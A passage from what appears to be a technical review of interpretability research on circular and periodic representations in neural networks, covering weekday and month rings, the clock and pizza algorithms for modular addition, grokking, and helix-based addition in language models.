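This helps explain the circle of twentieth-century years that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2. Modell and colleagues rescaled the same activations to equal length, plotted them in three dimensions, and saw a single winding curve, more like a bent timeline than a cycle.

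Modell and colleagues treat a feature as a set of values with a distance between them, such as the number of years between two events or the number of days between two dates, counted the shorter way round the year. Suppose the cosine similarity between the activations for two nearby values depends smoothly on the squared distance between the values and falls as that distance grows. They prove that lengths along the curve of activations are then proportional to lengths in the feature. The part of the curve from March to June would be as long as the part from June to September.

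To test this, they linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest route between points along these links. For dates in an OpenAI model that turns text into vectors, the route lengths had a 0.97 correlation with the calendar intervals. Colour names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, but the distances matched less closely, and they had first removed pale colours, names taken from fruits and gemstones, and some outliers.

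GPT-2's years were almost perfectly in order but unevenly spaced, with recent years further apart. Replacing each year with the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, raised the correlation to 0.99. On that scale, the distance from 1990 to 1999 is nearly five times the distance from 1900 to 1909. The researchers introduced this scale after the plain count of years had failed, so the good fit describes the data more than it confirms a prediction. The fit does suggest that GPT-2's years lack the translation symmetry that Karkada and colleagues assume, in which all nine-year gaps are equivalent.

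The two theories also differ at very short distances. If similarity falls exponentially, the squared distance between two vectors grows in proportion to the interval, so halving the interval divides the distance by only about 1.4. A curve with this property is jagged at every scale, and its measured length keeps growing as one adds points, but the theorem about lengths requires a smooth curve. This may be why Modell and colleagues found a good match only after reducing the OpenAI vectors to a few principal components, which removes the higher harmonics and smooths the curve.

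### Circles from a shortage of room

Word vectors have to reproduce co-occurrences, so a co-occurrence matrix with cyclic symmetry leads directly to a ring. A network with a different objective may not have this reason to form one. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, by Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, studies autoencoders that take a list of which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage, compress it into fewer dimensions and then recover it. The compressed list has too few dimensions to give each word a separate direction, which would make recovery perfect.

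The usual account of superposition treats the resulting overlap between directions as noise, which the network keeps small and removes with a ReLU. Prieto and colleagues show that overlap can help if words occur together. Before the ReLU, the recovered value for word *i* is

‖*w*ᵢ‖² *f*ᵢ + Σ (*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ) *f*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ

where *f* is 1 for words in the passage and 0 for the rest, *w* is a word's direction, the sum runs over all other words and *b* is a constant offset. If "Christmas" and "December" often occur together and their directions are similar, the presence of "December" adds to the value for "Christmas". If all twelve months are present, their contributions nearly cancel, because they point in all directions around the ring, and the network does not wrongly report "Christmas".

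The effect can be large. The network could barely recover the word "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but related words improved recovery in 81% of the real passages that contained it. When those related words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and the negative offset suppressed most of the false signal.

In the autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a ring like the one PCA finds in the word lists. But the ring depended on a shortage of dimensions. A ReLU autoencoder given twelve artificial features correlated in a cycle arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it put them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to keep each pair apart. With twelve, it gave each feature its own direction, and the circle disappeared. In the Wikipedia autoencoders, the months also lost their ring as the number of dimensions grew,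 while the Roman numerals from one to ten still had an ordered arrangement.

Weight decay, a common training penalty on the squared size of the weights, favours the use of correlations. A network that keeps *d* words apart by filtering out interference needs directions of about length 1 for each word, so its squared weights add up to about *d*. A network that projects the words onto their *m* main principal components needs a total of only *m*. In the Wikipedia experiments, words with related meanings formed clusters when the autoencoder had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought them back. This result is about clusters, but the months' ring comes from the same use of correlations.

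These autoencoders are much simpler than a language model, so their results apply to language models only by analogy. They still show that cyclic statistics alone do not guarantee a ring, because a network with enough dimensions and no pressure to use correlations can give each month its own direction.

Correlations are not necessary either. Networks trained on modular addition form circles even though no two numbers in their training data are correlated. Prieto and colleagues distinguish features that indicate whether something is present, such as the word "January", from features that encode a value, such as a coordinate or the cosine of an angle. Presence features form a ring only when correlations and limited capacity lead to one, while value features can form a ring or a map because the task requires those values.

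Their example of the second kind is a small network that learns the compass direction from one US city to another. Each pair of cities appears only once, so the data contain no correlations between cities. A linear probe still recovered the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted on, explaining 98% of the variance. Keeping only the dimensions for the two coordinates reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%. A language model's weekday ring could have both origins, if text statistics create the ring and later training on dates and intervals teaches the model to use it.

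### What a circle in a PCA plot can prove

If a plot shows the seven days around a ring in calendar order, the order is unlikely to be due to chance. Seven points can go around a ring in 360 orders if direction is ignored, and only one matches the calendar. Twelve months can go around in nearly 20 million. A researcher who looks at many layers and planes has more chances to find the right order by luck, but for months, even thousands of plots would be very unlikely to produce it. The plot is therefore good evidence that activations for nearby days are more alike than those for distant days.

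The sine and cosine shapes add little to this, because PCA produces them from any data with the right symmetry. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) showed the same for physical systems on a regular grid whose statistics look the same from every site. Their principal components correspond to waves on the grid, even though no part of such a system needs to store an angle. The discrete Fourier transform of the sampled configurations gives the size of each wave.

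Principal components can look like waves even when nothing in the data repeats. Shinn described this in a 2023 paper on "phantom oscillations", and Dyer and Kording explain the problem for neuroscientists in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (2023). In signals that change smoothly over time or space, most of the variance is in slow changes, and the components that capture slow changes efficiently look like sine waves. Dyer and Kording warn that very different datasets can therefore have similar principal components.

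Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, give an extreme case. They took 1,000 random steps in a space of 10,000 dimensions and ran PCA on the path. The position along component *k* at step *t* closely followed

cos(*πkt*/*n*)

where *n* is the number of steps. Plotting one component against another gives smooth, regular curves, although every step was random.

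Suppose that each step from one day to the next, Monday through Sunday, has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the earlier steps, as random steps in a high-dimensional space nearly are. The first two principal components then hold 80% of the variance, more than the 61% in the cyclic example, so a high share of variance is not evidence of a cycle.

The points in the plot form a horseshoe, with Monday and Sunday at its ends. These two days are 4.9 times as far apart as Monday and Tuesday, while on a ring the two distances would be equal. To distinguish a cycle from a smooth sequence, a researcher should therefore check whether the ends meet, preferably using distances in the full activation space. In that space, Monday and Sunday are 2.4 times as far apart as neighbouring days in the random walk, but no further apart than other neighbours in the cyclic example.

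A ring that passes this check may still not be used in any calculation. For example, the months form a closed ring in word vectors computed directly from Wikipedia counts, and those vectors have no later layers that could use the ring.

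## How small networks add on a circle

Unlike word vectors, small networks trained to add around a cycle use the rings they form to compute. In this task, called modular addition, the network receives two whole numbers *a* and *b* from 0 to *p* − 1 and must output the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by *p*. With *p* = 7, the same calculation finds the day five days after Thursday. Counting Monday as day 0, Thursday is day 3, and 3 + 5 = 8, which leaves a remainder of 1, or Tuesday.

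### A task with every answer known

For a given *p* there are only *p*² pairs of numbers to add, so researchers can run a network on all of them and compare its workings with methods they already understand. They can also train it on some pairs and test it on the rest to see whether it has learned a rule or only memorised answers.

The task became popular because of a surprising result in 2022. Alethea Power and co-workers at OpenAI trained a small transformer on half of all the pairs for *p* = 97, a set-up that *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) has since reproduced. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but it got the other pairs right only after much more training. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers have tracked a mechanism as it forms more completely in grokking than in any other controlled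 setting.

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, connected the delay to geometry. They found that networks generalise when their representations of the inputs become structured, and that this happens only in a "Goldilocks zone" of training settings, between those that lead to memorisation and those under which the network learns nothing useful. Later papers credit them with an early observation of the numbers' vectors arranged in a circle. A circle would help because 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 add up to the same angle, whereas if every number had an unrelated vector, learning the answer to one sum would not help the network with the other.

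### The clock algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for *p* = 113. It generalised after about 10,000 passes through the training data. From its weights and activations, they recovered the following procedure, which others later named the clock algorithm.

First, the embedding maps each number to a point on each of a few circles, one circle for each frequency *k* that the network uses. For the number *a*, the point's angle is *A* = 360°·*ka*/*p* and its coordinates are cos *A* and sin *A*. These are the harmonics from the weekday example, with 113 steps in the cycle instead of seven.

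The attention block and the MLP then combine the two inputs:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

Finally, the network scores each candidate answer *c*, whose angle is *C*, by how well it matches the total:

cos(*A* + *B* − *C*) = cos(*A* + *B*) cos *C* + sin(*A* + *B*) sin *C*

It adds these scores over all its frequencies, and the candidate with the highest total is the answer.

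The last step needs only a weighted sum, because cos *C* and sin *C* are fixed for each candidate. The middle step is harder because it multiplies one input by the other. Attention can do the multiplication because it scales the vector it copies from one position by an attention weight, which can depend on the other number.

### Thursday plus five days

We can follow the procedure with the week. On the plain circle, Thursday's angle is 154.3 degrees, with cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434. Five days are a turn of 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. The products give

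cos(*A* + *B*) = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.623

sin(*A* + *B*) = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) = 0.782

These are Tuesday's coordinates. The angles add up to 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn and 51.4 degrees more.

The table shows the score of each day for each harmonic.

| Candidate answer | First harmonic | Second harmonic | Third harmonic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
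| Monday, Wednesday | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| Sunday, Thursday | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| Friday, Saturday | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With the first harmonic alone, Tuesday scores highest at 1, but Monday and Wednesday each score 0.62. The third harmonic places those two days almost opposite Tuesday on the circle, which lowers their scores. With all three harmonics, Tuesday scores 3 and every other day scores −0.5.

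The extra frequencies matter much more when the cycle is long. With *p* = 113 and a single frequency, the nearest wrong answer scores 0.9985 against 1 for the right one, and a little noise could reverse their order. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is 16 away from it, scores 2.6.

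### Removing the frequencies

Nanda and colleagues first checked that the weights have the form the algorithm requires. The matrix that turns the MLP's 512 neurons into 113 scores consists almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's magnitude. The formula for the scores, with one fitted weight per frequency, explains 95% of the variance across all 1.4 million scores.

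They also removed parts of the computation, because a good fit could still miss what the network's performance depends on. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only those five reduced the loss, which was already tiny, by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving every answer the same probability.

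The five frequencies are therefore both sufficient and necessary, whereas Engels and colleagues showed only that the plane of the weekday ring is sufficient.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that Nanda and colleagues had identified the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how its ReLU neurons produce the required products.

Nanda and colleagues used the same analysis to study grokking, measuring the loss at each stage of training with only the five frequencies and then without them. The network memorised the training data during the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, the circular mechanism grew steadily while test performance hardly changed. Test performance suddenly improved only after the network had built this mechanism, when weight decay removed the memorised solution.

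### The pizza algorithm

The clock algorithm relies on attention to multiply. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) fixed the attention weights of some transformers at a constant, so that the attention block could only add the vectors of the two numbers. With *p* = 59, these networks still learned the task perfectly, and their embeddings still formed circles.

Thursday plus five days is Tuesday. The point halfway between Thursday (154.3 degrees) and "five days" (257.1 degrees) lies at 205.7 degrees from the centre, which is half the sum of the two angles. Monday plus one day is also Tuesday, and its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 25.7 degrees. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to Tuesday lie on one line through the centre. Each of the seven possible answers has its own line, and together these lines cut the disc into slices, which is how the pizza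 algorithm got its name.

To find the answer, the network has to identify the line and ignore which side of the centre the point is on. Doubling the angle does this, since 2 × 25.7 and 2 × 205.7 degrees are both Tuesday's angle after we drop any full turn. Zhong and colleagues explain how a network can double an angle *t* without multiplying, by using

|cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*

Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

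The resulting score for candidate *c* at frequency *k* is approximately

|cos(180°·*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(360°·*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart the two inputs are. The second is the clock's score. For "Thursday plus five days", the first factor is 0.62, so Tuesday's score falls from 1 to 0.62 and its neighbours' scores fall from 0.62 to 0.39. For "Friday plus four days", the inputs coincide on the circle and the factor is 1. For "Wednesday plus six days", it is 0.22 because the inputs are nearly opposite and their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. On a 12-hour clock, exactly opposite inputs such as 1 and 7 would give no information.

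Several frequencies help here too. Inputs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

### Telling the two apart

Both algorithms start from circular embeddings and can reach 100% accuracy, so plotting the embeddings or measuring test accuracy can't distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues distinguished them by how the network's output scores respond to the inputs.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similar the effects on a score are when each number's vector is changed slightly. In the pizza algorithm, only the sum of the two vectors matters, so the same change to either vector has the same effect. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other.

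They also looked at the right answer's score for every pair. This score should depend on *a* − *b* under the pizza formula but not under the clock formula. Distance irrelevance compares how much the score varies among pairs with the same difference to how much it varies overall. It is near 0 if the difference determines the score and near 1 if the difference has no influence.

| | Network with constant attention | Network with ordinary attention |
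|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the top six components of the embeddings | 91.4% | 100% |
| Algorithm | Pizza | Clock |

With just one circle of its embeddings kept, the constant-attention network's accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of *a* − *b*, as the pizza formula predicts. That formula explained about 99% of the variance in the remaining scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

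Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers with attention ranging from constant to ordinary. As attention increased, the learned algorithm changed from the pizza to the clock, with a fairly sharp boundary that shifted with the width of the network. Some networks seemed to combine the two.

Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task passed the test for circular embeddings, and only 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some that failed arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. The test is strict, since the top four components must average at least 99.5% agreement with pure waves. Even so, these low pass rates are a reason to qualify the statement in *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) that a two-dimensional circle is a "robust empirical regularity" across studies of modular addition.

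### Why training arrives at waves

A network could solve the task by storing a separate answer for every pair of inputs, so it is not obvious why training should favour sines and cosines. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) constructed cosine weights that give a two-layer network 100% accuracy, and found that several training methods produce roughly these weights. His networks had no attention, and their hidden units squared their inputs instead of using a ReLU. They grokked without weight decay, whereas Nanda and colleagues' transformers did not grok without some form of regularisation.

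Squaring supplies the missing multiplication. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, show how this works for a neuron whose weight for the number *j* is cos(*ωj* + *φ*). Its input for the pair *x* and *y* is the sum of two cosines, and the square of that sum contains

2 cos(*ωx* + *φ*) cos(*ωy* + *φ*) = cos(*ω*(*x* + *y*) + 2*φ*) + cos(*ω*(*x* − *y*))

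The first term on the right contains the total angle, shifted by 2*φ*. If the neuron's output weights are a cosine with the same shift, 2*φ*, the shifts cancel and the neuron raises the output for *x* + *y*. He and colleagues found that the output shift was twice the input shift in trained networks.

Each neuron also produces unwanted terms. These mostly cancel when the outputs of many neurons with evenly spread values of *φ* are added, but false peaks remain at 2*x* and 2*y*. For "Thursday plus five days", an idealised network with every frequency would score Tuesday at 2.5, Sunday and Thursday at 0.75, and the other four days at −1. The false peaks come from a factor that depends on *x* − *y*, as in the pizza algorithm.

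He and colleagues trained their networks with ReLU neurons. A ReLU is half its input plus half the absolute value of its input, and the first part cancels across neurons. The remaining absolute value responds equally to positive and negative inputs, as a square does. When the team replaced the ReLU in a trained network with a square or an absolute value, accuracy stayed at 100%. When they replaced it with *x* or *x*³, accuracy fell to about 4%, the same as guessing for *p* = 23.

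*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) stresses that showing a network can use waves does not explain why it does. One proposed reason is the margin, the difference between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong one. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues proved in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) that a network that uses every frequency has the largest possible margin for a fixed total size of the weights. The proof requires an unusual way of measuring the size of the weights, so it does not describe ordinary training exactly.

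He and colleagues describe how the network reaches its solution during training. At the start, each neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. The frequencies grow separately, and the one that starts strongest, with its input and output shifts best aligned, comes to dominate the neuron. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, prove a related result for a broader class of tasks. Two-layer networks learn these tasks one frequency at a time, in an order determined by how the inputs are encoded.

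The usual encoding for modular addition gives every number its own input and contains all frequencies equally, so the frequencies a network learns can depend on chance. When *p* is prime, switching from one frequency to another only relabels the numbers, so the task doesn't favour frequency 1, which places the numbers around the circle in their usual order. At frequency 14 with *p* = 113, for example, neighbours on the circle differ by eight. The statistics of text, by contrast, favour the lowest frequency.

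### One algorithm or several

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one method. It compares this method to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

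A prime such as 113 has no factors except 1 and itself, but a wave can still give an approximate remainder. Frequency 14 repeats about every 8.07 numbers, so it roughly gives the remainder after division by 8. Other frequencies roughly give other remainders, and the right answer is the only number that fits them all. When the modulus was 66, which has smaller factors such as 6 and 11, the team's networks preferred frequencies that divide it exactly.

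This account also explains why a few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number required grows only with the logarithm of *p*. For *p* = 113, their formula shows that twelve random frequencies give at least an even chance of a margin above half its maximum. Doubling *p* raises the number needed by only one. They also found logarithmic growth in trained networks, except those with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learn nearly all the frequencies. They don't know why adding an embedding changes this.

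The unification depends partly on the level of description. The template requires only that neurons respond to groups of numbers that are close together on some circle, as any neuron that computes a wave does. McCracken and colleagues compare the template to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures.

In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined the inputs to the MLP neurons in a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the neurons by frequency and applied PCA to each group. In both networks, two components explained more than 99% of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as expected from the pizza algorithm, rather than forming the bare circle expected from the clock algorithm.

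Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the comparison with 703 trained networks of each type, recording which pair of inputs each neuron responded to most strongly. The patterns for constant and ordinary attention were nearly the same. But when networks received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, their points formed a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface that keeps the angles of *a* and *b* separate in four dimensions. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

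Their evidence about what enters the MLP is strong, but Zhong and colleagues based their distinction mainly on the final scores. A shared disc in the middle does not explain why the right answer's score depends on *a* − *b* so much more in one network than in the other. Zhong and colleagues classify a network as a pizza if its distance irrelevance is below 0.6. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied their test to networks with *p* = 31 and found much higher values, between 0.976 and 0.990. It also warns that a good fit to one formula is weak evidence, because clock-type waves explain 81% of the variance in artificial pizza scores.

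Researchers have not settled whether the known algorithms for modular addition are versions of a single algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) treats the Chinese Remainder account as having unified them, while *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) lists the clock, the pizza and the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem as separate algorithms. In the main accounts, neurons specialise in single frequencies, and the right answer scores highest because several waves peak there together. The accounts differ on how the network combines the two inputs, and on how large a difference in that step makes two algorithms distinct.

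### From small networks to models trained on text

These networks are trained on a single task, with data in which every number is equally common, and their weights serve no other purpose. Nanda and colleagues caution that their analysis took extensive manual work and that their measures of progress apply only to small networks on this task. A language model learns numbers and weekdays from sentences, and the statistics of that text already give it rings. It may also add by a method that suits decimal numerals better than a seven-day cycle. A weekday ring in a language model therefore does not show that the model uses the clock algorithm.

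Circular embeddings alone don't establish which algorithm a network uses, because in small networks the same embeddings can feed a clock, a pizza or a mixture of both. A pizza with only the first harmonic would be weakest when the day and the duration are nearly opposite on the circle. That happens for two starting days at every duration, so its errors should be spread evenly over the durations. Mistral 7B's errors instead fell mostly on durations of more than four days. This doesn't rule out a pizza with several frequencies, because the errors may come from how the model represents the duration.

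A network can also use a circle that is hidden when the numbers are in their usual order. An earlier study reported that transformers trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, with no clear structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* first reorders the numbers. With *p* = 7, repeated multiplication by 3 visits 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 before returning to 1. Multiplying two numbers means adding their positions in this cycle, so a network can multiply by adding on a circle. Researchers looking for periodic features in a language model must also guess the right cycle, which may not have seven steps for weekday questions. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the shared addition mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B works in base 10, even for questions about weekdays and months.

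## How large language models compute with periodic features

As whole numbers increase, their last digit repeats every ten steps, and they alternate between odd and even. Language models trained on ordinary text represent numbers partly through such cycles, and at least one uses the same cycles to answer questions about months and days.

### A line and four circles

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three open models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. Each of these numbers from 0 to 99 is a single token in all three models.

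To look for cycles, they ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform to the activation vectors after the first layer. The transform measures how strongly the vectors repeat at each period, and it had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The numbers from 0 to 99 also lay almost evenly along the first principal component. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two patterns in one formula:

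*h*(*a*) ≈ *C* · (*a*, cos(360°·*a*/2), sin(360°·*a*/2), … , cos(360°·*a*/100), sin(360°·*a*/100))

The list contains the number itself and a cosine and sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix *C* maps these nine values into activation space. They call the shape a generalised helix because several circles share one straight direction, whereas GPT-2's helix of word positions has a single circle.

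The sum 6 + 8 shows what each circle contributes.

| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Total, without full turns | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | all even numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19, … |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 4, 14, 24, … |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | 14, 114, … |

Without noise, the circle with period 100 would be enough to identify any answer below 100. But neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 14 into 13 or 15. On the circle with period 10, neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart, but 14 and 24 are at the same point. Combining the rough size from the long period with the exact last digit from the short ones gives the answer.

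In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-XL further to add numbers up to 260, then converted the output of each attention block and MLP into scores for the possible answers. Some outputs favoured all numbers close to the right answer, while others favoured all numbers with the same remainder as the right answer after division by, for example, 2 or 10. The strongest short periods were near 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, which all fit into 10 a whole number of times.

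When the same network was trained on addition from a random start, it was less accurate and did not develop the short periods. Starting it with the token vectors of a pretrained model brought its test accuracy to 100%. The useful cycles therefore came from the original training on text. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds the same Fourier peaks in several kinds of language model and attributes them to the models' shared training data and way of splitting text into tokens. It also proves that a peak at some period is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to read off a number's remainder after division by that period, so a Fourier plot alone doesn't show that a model has a usable circle.

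### Evidence that models add with the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by patching. They gave the model a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation vector at that number with the vector the helix formula gives for the right number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. The table shows the rise in GPT-J at the best layer.

| Replacement vector | Rise in the right answer's score |
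|---|---|
| The model's own vector | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, so the formula would not fit arbitrary data. Removing the helix's dimensions did about as much damage as removing the whole vector. The helix therefore seems both sufficient and necessary for addition in GPT-J. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the nine principal components worked better than the helix, which suggests that the model's representations of numbers have structure that the helix does not capture.

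At the last token, where the model produces its answer, GPT-J's activations fit a helix for the sum. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two input helices to this token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into scores. Kantamneni and Tegmark interpret this as the clock algorithm, which adds angles by multiplying cosines and sines, but they could not isolate the multiplication. Other algorithms can also start and end with circles, as the pizza algorithm does in small networks. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

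GPT-J's addition errors are consistent with a code that represents numbers on separate circles. Its wrong numerical answers were ten too low in 45.7% of cases and ten too high in 27.9%, so the last digit was usually right. Failures to carry do not seem to explain these errors, because answers that were ten too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than ten. The researchers suspect that the errors arise in the final step, where the features with short periods also raise the scores of numbers ten away from the correct answer.

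Models represent numbers along a line, but in GPT-J this line was too imprecise for exact addition, which may be why models also use circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's numbers that explained 99.7% of the variance, then added numbers by adding their positions on it. For answers below 100, this was right less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. *Close enough?* (2026) cites a related finding by Štefánik and co-workers that the accuracy of a model's arithmetic can be predicted from how closely its representation of the answer follows sine waves.

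### The bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They argue that language models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics", rather than by running a general algorithm or memorising every sum.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" located the parts of Llama3-8B that matter for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and then examined individual MLP neurons. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to preserve most of the model's performance. Many of them activated in a recognisable pattern. One neuron, for example, was active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, such as "226 − 68 =", and slightly raised the scores of 158 and the other numbers in that range. Other neurons responded to an even first number or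 to a particular remainder. The correct number gets its score from many such neurons combined, not from a single rule.

An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same sum lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from unrelated rules.

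These experiments show that the neurons matter in the cases their labels predict. Whether they amount to an algorithm depends partly on how one describes them. For example, a neuron that responds to even numbers also follows a wave with period 2, and one that responds to a range of answers indicates the answer's approximate size. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the important neurons in GPT-J using waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 plus a linear term, which preserved roughly 75% of the neurons' performance. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features contribute, but consider them only one part of a more complex mechanism. They also acknowledge that people chose the categories of rules, and that their results may not apply to models that read numbers one digit at a time.

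### Six months after August

A model could add weekdays or months directly on a circle with the matching period, 7 for weekdays and 12 for months. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B does this. They asked it questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays and the 24-hour clock, then compared its internal computations with those it uses for ordinary addition.

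For durations of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Engels and colleagues for Llama 3 8B, because the prompts and the model version differ. Wording has a large effect on accuracy, which fell to 41% when Feucht and colleagues rephrased the weekday question as one about a deadline.

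The model's errors are a first sign that it doesn't add months by rotating around a twelve-month circle. If it did, "four months after November" would be no harder than "four months after January". For durations of up to two cycles (24 months), the model answered every month question correctly when the answer came before the end of the year, but only 55% when the count passed December. Questions that pass December also tend to have longer durations, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wrapping around.

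### The switch at layer 18

To find where the model combines the month and the duration, the team used distributed alignment search, a method that learns which subspace of the activations contains a chosen piece of information. Take the prompts "two months after April" and "six months after October". If a subspace at the last token contains only the starting month, then copying its contents from the October prompt into the April prompt should change the answer to December, two months after October. The new activation vector is

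*h*\* = *h*₁ + *RR*ᵀ(*h*₂ − *h*₁)

where *h*₁ comes from the April prompt, *h*₂ from the October prompt, and the columns of *R* span the subspace. Training adjusts *R*, but not the model, until the swaps produce the predicted answers as often as possible. The team trained separate subspaces for the starting value, the duration and the answer, using only prompts that the model answered correctly, and tested them on new pairs.

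| Successful swaps at layer 18 | Starting value, before the MLP | Duration, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The success rate for swapping the starting month drops by about 80 percentage points immediately after the layer 18 MLP, so this MLP seems to read the two inputs and write the result. Plain sums follow a similar pattern, although their two inputs are already harder to separate before the MLP.

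The subspaces have up to eight dimensions for months and weekdays. Seven days can vary along at most six, so a subspace can be large enough to hold them in any arrangement. A successful swap therefore shows where the model represents the day, but not whether the days form a circle. To test for a circle, Feucht and colleagues trained circular probes, which predict the cosine and sine of a value's angle on its cycle. At the token that names the day or month, the probes detected a circle throughout the layers. At the last token, they could not reliably detect a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer was already available after layer 18.

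The missing circle is suggestive, but it could be a limitation of the probes, which used only the top five principal components. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues had to subtract the effects of the starting day and the duration before they could see a ring of answers at the last token. Similar effects might hide a faint ring at layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B.

### Swapping sums and months

A more direct test moves an intermediate result from a month question to an addition problem. August is the eighth month, so if the model answers "six months after August" by first computing 6 + 8 = 14, that result should also work as the answer to a plain sum. The team copied the intermediate result into prompts of the form "*a* + *b* =", using the subspaces that the search had found for the two answers. The model never produced a month, and in over 60% of cases it produced the predicted sum (14 in this example)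 or that sum plus 100.

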